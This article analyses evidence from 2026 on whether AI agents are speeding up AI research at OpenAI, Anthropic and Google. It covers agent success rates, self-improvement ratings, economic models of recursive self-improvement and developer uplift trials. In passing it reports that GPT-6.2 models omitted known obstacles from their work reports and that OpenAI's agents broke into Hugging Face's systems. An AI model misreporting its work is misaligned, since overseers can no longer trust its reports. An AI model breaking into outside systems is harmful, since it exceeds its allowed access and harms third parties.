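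The most useful figures measure whether the agents succeed. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge real tasks from its researchers, excluding those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In its November update, OpenAI estimates that agents succeeded on their own at 13% of four- to eight-hour tasks in March and 35% in October.

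### Six agent workdays a day

The AI Security Institute's letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gives a later figure for agent use. The institute published the letter on 30 November at Burnham's request, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Citing the letter, Inc. Russia reports that each OpenAI researcher directs almost six eight-hour workdays of agent work a day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. At list prices, the agents' work in September cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares. OpenAI's own cost of running the agents may be much lower.

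Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives the exact figure in OpenAI's November report as 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May. The two accounts agree on the size of the rise but disagree about when the figure was half a workday. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day, compared with 3.1 in August.

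An agent workday measures running time, however, so it is not equivalent to a human workday. An agent that monitors a training run all night may log a full workday for a task a person would have done with a few glances. Researchers also discard much of what agents produce. As eWeek notes, the August figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they can replace.

### Naam's fifteen minutes

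In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science-fiction writer Naam (2026) sees much slower progress. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself but doubts that this will lead to runaway growth. He reads an OpenAI chart as showing that the length of real research tasks that agents do reliably without help stayed near 15 minutes from January to July 2026.

The word "reliably" removes most of this statement's apparent conflict with the research-intern claim and the rising success rates. Suppose agents improved as follows.

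| Length of task for a person | Success in January | Success in July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 55% | 70% |
| 3 hours | 20% | 40% |

The length of task that agents complete at least 80% of the time rises only from 15 minutes to about 19, while the length they complete half the time rises from a little over one hour to about two. Agents can therefore get much better at long tasks while the length they handle reliably hardly changes. The slow improvement at the 80% level may come from obstacles that have little to do with length, such as an unclear request or a missing permission.

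Agents that often fail can still do a lot of useful work. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at a time by mid-October, and over 10% were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If one attempt at a task succeeds 35% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 73% of the time. But agents based on the same model tend to fail in the same way, and somebody has to recognise the attempt that worked, which is often difficult. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

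The periods also differ, since Naam's reading ends in July and OpenAI's figures for unaided work run to October. Much of the growth in agent use came after July, as did the release of GPT-6 Astra.

Both series depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate as well as on the models. The success rate can stay flat while models improve if researchers give better models harder tasks of the same length, and it can rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learn which tasks suit agents. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise since March. Naam's 15-minute figure is therefore good evidence that people could not leave agents alone with most research work in the first half of 2026, but weaker evidence that the agents had stopped improving.

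Agents' success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. From August to October, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure. They could answer 72% of technical questions but succeeded in only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. Those environments supply the tasks and scores for reinforcement learning, so agents are still poor at one of the jobs that would matter most for training their successors.

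### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models came from, which few developers have done publicly. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. AI models helped implement those ideas.

Their answers for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, were different. Pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

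These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to say who had an idea that emerged from a long conversation. Still, they bear directly on where the ideas came from, unlike counts of code and running time. Pre-training may have come first because its score, the loss, is unusually clear and small experiments can test a suggestion quickly.

People also still made most of the judgements. Researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste", the sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing, and that the agents' work needs close checking before anyone scales it up. One pre-training researcher agreed that people are still better at choosing ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

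### The "High" rating for self-improvement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for AI self-improvement. The April 2025 version rates a model "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with their 2024 baseline. The next level, "Critical", requires fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

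In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of its three new models reached "High" in self-improvement. Four months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" and called it the first such model it had deployed externally, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that rating. The wording leaves open whether an internal model reached "High" earlier.

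The card lists five tests.

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that runs faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip and gives the same output |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model on a given task within fixed time and computing power |
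| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on competition data and predict data it has not seen |

Thezvi describes the improvement on the NanoGPT test as a huge jump, but doubts that the five tests are enough on their own. They all have a correct answer or a score fixed in advance, and agents already do well under those conditions. None requires the model to decide what is worth researching.

A staff survey comes closer to the threshold's definition, using almost exactly the comparison the framework calls for. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career human engineer together with a 2024 model. The sample is small, though, and the engineer was hypothetical. A researcher might also prefer the model because it is available at any hour and can work on many tasks at once, even if a good engineer would understand the project better.

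"High in AI self-improvement" therefore means that the model is a very good research assistant, not that it improves itself. In a September policy post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today".

The card also gives a reason to be careful with OpenAI's success rates. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and such omissions make it harder for a person or the classifier to notice that a task failed.

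### Google's share of AI-written code

Google's best-known figure is the share of its new code that AI generates. Chief executive Sundar Pichai put it at more than a quarter in October 2024, and Google has since reported 50% and then 75%. Engineers review the code before the company uses it.

Google's figure for the share of its code written by AI covers the whole company, including Search, Gmail, Maps and Android as well as Gemini, so it is mainly about software engineering. If Google's engineers write as much code themselves as they did in 2024, a rise from 25% to 75% means the company now produces three times as much code. If the total has stayed the same, its engineers write a third of what they used to. The share alone is not enough to tell which happened, and knowing that would still not establish whether Gemini improved faster.

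AlphaEvolve's results are more informative because Google measured an effect on model development, a 1% reduction in Gemini's training time. The reduction is small and comes from one tool, and Google announced it in May 2025, before agents did much research.

OpenAI's figures are more relevant to the question because they cover its research organisation and include failures. Google appears to share less, even with governments. Inc. Russia's account of the letter lists OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google, among the sources of the AI Security Institute's data. Two days before the letter came out, Burnham did ask Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, what the company was seeing in its own research.

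### The missing estimate

Neither company has published an estimate of how much its models would have improved without AI. OpenAI says agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research, but that overall progress will probably increase more slowly than its figures for agent use.

One of OpenAI's surveys allows a rough guess. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Someone who is indifferent between a full team without agents and 60% of the team with them thinks the two would achieve about the same. If a team's output is proportional to its size, agents multiply that output by

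1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7

The answer about computing power gives 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4. Both estimates are likely to be too high, because a team that loses 40% of its people usually loses less than 40% of its output. If output grows with the square root of headcount, the 1.7 estimate falls to 1.3. The answers are also guesses about a hypothetical trade, and they concern a team's output, not how fast models improve. Both estimates are still far lower than six or eight agent workdays a day would suggest. If the 1.7 estimate is right, an agent workday adds about a tenth as much as a researcher's own.

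OpenAI's capability scores suggest a small acceleration at most. Its frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. If OpenAI's earlier pace was also 14 points a year, it would now be progressing 1.17 times as fast, and AI would account for at most 15% of the current pace, by the same calculation as for Anthropic. The comparison is rough because the two indices differ and Epoch AI's covers several developers. Thezvi also finds too few data points to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra is above the trend.

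OpenAI may have been able to go faster. In the summer it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It also moved researchers to safety and alignment, where documented work rose by 77% between January and September.

### Reasons to exaggerate and to understate

Both companies sell the coding agents whose usefulness they report, so high figures help promote their products and can attract investors and researchers. OpenAI has another reason to report high figures, because it had publicly promised an AI research intern by September 2026 and then judged for itself whether it had kept that promise. According to a social media post reproduced with Naam's essay, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company's top priority is AI that can do AI research, ahead of models that sell.

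Companies can also gain from appearing slower. Admitting to fast automated research can bring stricter regulation, commit a company to costly safeguards under its own policy, and show competitors which methods work. Anthropic's public August report gave a milder impression than its private one. According to Inc. Russia's summary, the Institute's letter also says that companies increasingly use their most capable models internally for months before release, so public figures may lag behind their internal progress.

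OpenAI has reasons to emphasize both AI's contribution to its research and human control over it, so it is hard to tell whether its claims overstate or understate AI's role. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at about the same time as the September post. Evidence of acceleration supports that call, while the statement that people still set the priorities reassures regulators. The interviews about GPT-6.2 Astra are more believable than either general claim because they specify the stages of development where AI did and did not contribute ideas.

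## How faster research work becomes faster progress

Suppose AI makes 70% of the work in a research project ten times faster and leaves the other 30% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 7 days for the first part and 30 for the second, so the speed-up of the whole is

1 / (0.3 + 0.07) ≈ 2.7

Even if AI did the first part instantly, the project would still take 30 days, making it only 3.3 times as fast. In AI research, the part that stays slow may be waiting for training runs, deciding what to test or checking results. This helps explain why OpenAI's models are improving only slightly faster than before, even though its agents can do almost six workdays of work per researcher each day.

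The formula's speed-up is too low in one respect, because the formula assumes every project needs the same mix of work. When code takes much less time to write, researchers can use more of it, for example by running ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Cobb-Douglas, a standard formula in economics, allows for some of this substitution and gives a speed-up of 10<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 5, in the same example. But AI progress need not speed up by either amount, because researchers also need chips for their experiments and tend to find the easiest improvements first.

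### When progress sustains itself

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of innovation in 1995 that takes the growing difficulty of research into account. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. In a simplified form, it has four quantities:

- A is the efficiency of AI methods. Doubling A halves the training compute needed to reach a given performance.
- R is research effort, which combines people's work, AI's work and experiment compute.
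- λ is how strongly extra effort raises the pace. It is below 1 if, for example, researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β is how quickly improvements become harder to find.

growth rate of A = constant × R<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

If λ and β are both 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, but each doubling of A halves it. A company then has to double its research effort every time A doubles to keep the same pace. Steady progress has similarly required more and more research in industries from farming to semiconductors.

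AI can supply some of that extra effort, because better methods produce better AI, which then helps with research. Suppose R grows in proportion to A<sup>s</sup>. Progress keeps accelerating without any additional staff or chips if

(λ / β) × s > 1

The table shows one example on each side of this threshold, with λ and β equal to 1. The starting pace is 1.

| Doublings of A so far | Pace if each doubling raises effort 1.5-fold (s ≈ 0.58) | Pace if each doubling raises effort 2.5-fold (s ≈ 1.32) |
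|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 1.95 |

AI makes research faster in both columns, since without it the pace would fall to 0.5 after the first doubling. A company in the middle column can also speed up for years if it adds people and chips quickly enough. A doubled pace therefore does not show that a company has crossed the threshold. Burtsev (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He compares the feedback to an epidemic, in which cases increase only if each one causes more than one other. A company just above the threshold may at first look no different from one that is only spending more.

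Burtsev also shows that several companies can cross the threshold together when none of them would alone. Suppose each improvement at one of two similar companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Each company alone is below the threshold of 1, but every improvement leads to 1.1 others across the two. Sharing between organisations could therefore make automated research more explosive, and secrecy could hold it back. This result comes from a model, and nobody has measured how much improvement passes between real companies.

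Crossing the threshold need not cause an explosion either. If each improvement leads to 1.3 others after four months, the feedback can multiply improvements by at most 1.3<sup>3</sup>, or about 2.2, in a year. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Long training runs would keep that time from approaching zero. Improvements may also become so hard to find that the company falls back below the threshold.

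### Can more research work replace chips?

The equation above represents research effort as a single quantity, but AI directly increases only the work done by people and agents. If that work can replace experiment compute, a shortage of chips matters little, but if every idea needs a large training run, extra ideas have to wait for compute.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let L be research labour, whether by people or AI, and E experiment compute. When the two have equal weight,

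R = [0.5L<sup>ρ</sup> + 0.5E<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The table shows what happens to research effort when labour increases and compute stays the same.

| σ | Effort with ten times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2× | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies responded when computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should then shift its spending strongly towards computing.

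Their first version counts all research compute equally. The price of computing fell, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher, so labour and compute appear to be good substitutes, with σ well above 1. Their second version counts how many experiments a company can afford at the scale of the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. The companies did not replace these experiments with more researchers, so labour and compute appear to be strong complements, with σ near zero.

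The disagreement is therefore about what counts as an experiment. Suppose a company has ten times the compute, but the leading models are also ten times as large. In the first version, the company has ten times as much compute for research, while in the second it can run no more experiments than before. Which version is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small models. Results from small and larger models agreed in DataComp-LM, which supports the first version. OpenAI's early advice on how to balance model size and the amount of training text was mistaken, which supports the second.

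Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's team, which calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive in its paper. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute the experts' disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly give its teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

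METR foresaw no such bottleneck at Anthropic, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot tell how METR assessed the company's supply of chips for experiments.

### Is the loop strong enough?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI had crossed the threshold. They assumed that efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year. Steady growth at the same rate implies that the return to research, λ/β, is 1. They also estimated from Epoch AI's data that doubling a model's efficiency or training compute adds about 4.5 points to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Research effort would therefore have to roughly double for every 4.5 points, or rise about 15% per point.

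To estimate the actual increase, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09). This is close to the middle column of the first table, where the pace falls unless a company adds staff or chips.

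Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seemed to be getting stronger. They think the staff's fourfold figure is probably too high. The figure also covers only labour. If labour accounts for a little over half of research effort and compute for the rest, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort only about 2.1-fold, or 5% per point.

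The threshold is just as uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% per point would be enough. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit has achieved less, and the threshold is above 15%. "Not yet" is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but a small change in the assumptions could reverse it.

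Progress could also cross the threshold only briefly. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or just under two, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, software that uses half of a chip's maximum speed can get only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and expect them because AI will help more with some parts of training than with others.

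The calculation leaves out a slower feedback loop through revenue. More capable AI earns its developer more money, which pays for the chips, data and staff to build still more capable AI. A developer's progress could accelerate this way even if better methods alone did not sustain it, as long as the developer can keep finding enough electricity, chips and investors.

Naam is more sceptical. He wrote in late September that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength links to a paper from the Elasticity Institute, and Cunningham and all his co-authors belong to that institute. But their figures of 9% and 15% imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times as strong. With the 15% threshold, Naam's estimate implies that research effort has risen only 1.5% to 3% per point, or about 1.3- to 1.6-fold since February 2025. This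 is far below what Anthropic's staff reported, but it is still possible because staff may overestimate AI's help and AI does not directly supply more chips for experiments.

According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam had argued in support of his view that there was no sign yet of an acceleration. METR's November finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled contradicts that supporting argument. It does not refute his estimate of the loop or that of Cunningham and colleagues, because both estimates are for a fixed supply of staff and chips, and Anthropic was adding more of both. The same post describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. One would expect this pattern below the threshold.

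### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of research

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra reasoned in the opposite direction, from the overall pace to the speed of the research behind it. She wrote this personal post without access to the unredacted report. Linch (2026) reports in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that she estimated the research speed-up at about tenfold, as if every researcher at Anthropic did ten days' work in one. Linch, who campaigns for slowing AI development, explains that AI speeds up only the research, not the growth in chips and data, so research must become far more than twice as fast to double the overall pace.

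A rough calculation shows how a doubled pace could imply a figure of this size. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold. On a logarithmic scale, total progress per year is

ln(4.5) + ln(3) = 1.50 + 1.10 = 2.60

Doubling the pace raises the total to 5.21. If training compute still contributes 1.50, better methods must contribute 3.70, or 3.4 times as much as before. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. If compute for experiments stays the same, labour must speed up by a factor of 3.4<sup>1/0.55</sup>, or about nine.

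Kwa uses the formula to calculate that researchers need to be only 3.5 times as fast (2<sup>1/0.55</sup>) to double the speed of research and development. His figure is lower because he doubles only the output of research, while the calculation above doubles all progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs.

The tenfold figure also depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR's best guess was that AI caused 80% of the increase. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

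| Current pace relative to the old pace | AI's share of the increase | Speed-up of research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 9× |
| 1.9 | 100% | 8× |
| 1.9 | 80% | 4× |
| 1.4 | 80% | 2.5× |

The result falls by half when AI accounts for 80% of the increase instead of all of it, because the other causes also have to act through the slow part of progress. Raising labour's exponent in the formula from 0.55 to 0.7 lowers the figure in the first row from 9 to about 6, while reducing the exponent to 0.4 raises the figure to about 21. The calculation also ignores that a faster pace uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the true speed-up may be higher. A tenfold speed-up is therefore possible but near the top of what METR's central estimates support.

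With σ at 0.5 and the same weights as in Greenblatt's formula, even unlimited labour could make research only 2.2 times as fast, short of the 3.4 times needed to double the pace through labour alone. Either Anthropic's researchers can replace experiment compute with labour more easily than Whitfill and Wu's second version suggests, or AI helps them get more out of each chip, or AI deserves less credit than METR gives it.

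The same numbers allow a rough update to the estimates of the loop's strength. At a pace of 1.9, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase, methods improve about 2.2 times as fast as they would without AI. Claude's score has risen by at least 16 points since February 2025, so research effort has risen by at most about 5% per point. The loop would then have to be about three times as strong to sustain itself, a figure between Cunningham and colleagues' estimate and Naam's. But 5% is an average, and METR thinks AI's contribution grew during the last year, so the most recent points may each have added much more.

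Cotra's warning that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on the acceleration compounding, that is, on Anthropic being above the threshold. The November evidence does not establish that. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her saying that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

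### From eight times the code to better research

Thomas Kwa started instead from the eightfold rise in code merged per Anthropic contributor. He asked how much faster a researcher without AI would have to work at everything to be as useful as one with it. Speeding up a researcher this way differs from hiring more people, since ten researchers usually can't finish one project ten times as fast as one.

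In the simplest version, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI does nothing for the other half. With the Cobb-Douglas formula, the researcher uplift U is

U = M<sup>β</sup> = 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8

where M is the increase in code and β is now the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa then varied how easily extra code can replace other work, which he also measures with an elasticity σ. The result hardly changes.

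| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it as it becomes faster to write. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which also frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time on it, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out when code output has grown about eightfold.

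The eightfold rise is also evidence against the bottleneck formula's assumption that the mix of work is fixed. If every project needed the same ratio of code to other work, and coding used to take half of researchers' time, then making coding instant would at most double the code they produce.

All this assumes that the new code is as valuable as the old, but AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial with software developers, the ten who did tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with it. Kwa took a middle figure of 1.83, which reduces the real increase in code to 4.4-fold. After allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, he got an uplift of between 1.8 and 2.1. He doubts that longer code explains most of the rise in output per person, because most of that rise came after late 2025, when AI was already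 writing most of the code. Output per person was then 2.5 times the old level, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times that old level in the next two quarters.

His colleague Nate Rush thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and about half of the code is worth very little, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's simplest formula then gives an uplift of only about 1.6. Anthropic could settle part of this dispute by measuring how much of its new code it can delete without losing anything useful.

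Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. It is lower than Cotra's partly because he uses data from the second quarter of 2026, before the newest internal models, and assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also makes the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, his simplest estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Both methods could be roughly right if AI became much more useful between spring and October, but the gap is large enough that at least one may be badly wrong.

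### Trials and surveys of researcher uplift

A randomised trial can avoid many of these assumptions by comparing similar tasks with and without AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI. They took about 20% longer when they could, although they believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

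Models and coding tools have improved greatly since the trial, so its measurement of AI is now mainly of historical interest. Its finding about people's judgement may have held up better. Even after using AI on the tasks, the developers misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points, so employees' estimates of their own uplift need independent checks.

METR began a follow-up with newer tools later in 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, but both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR considered the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The tasks on which AI helps most were probably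 missing, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial showed.

As AI becomes more useful, it becomes harder to run trials that take it away. METR avoided that problem by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. They typically estimated that AI raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. When METR used the same wording to ask about different dates, the median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027.

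The survey has serious weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to do so. The figure of 1.3 for March 2025 covers a period when AI was slowing developers down in the trial, although the two groups and their tasks were different. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group METR examined. They may have been more realistic, or the trial's result may have made them too cautious.

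METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. This is a reason to doubt the twelvefold average that Anthropic's staff reported in October, though those employees had much stronger models and METR's survey took place at least six months earlier. METR recommends that companies ask managers, who can compare what whole teams deliver, instead of relying on individuals to judge themselves. It also suggests taking AI away from some workers for a month to show what their teams can achieve without it.
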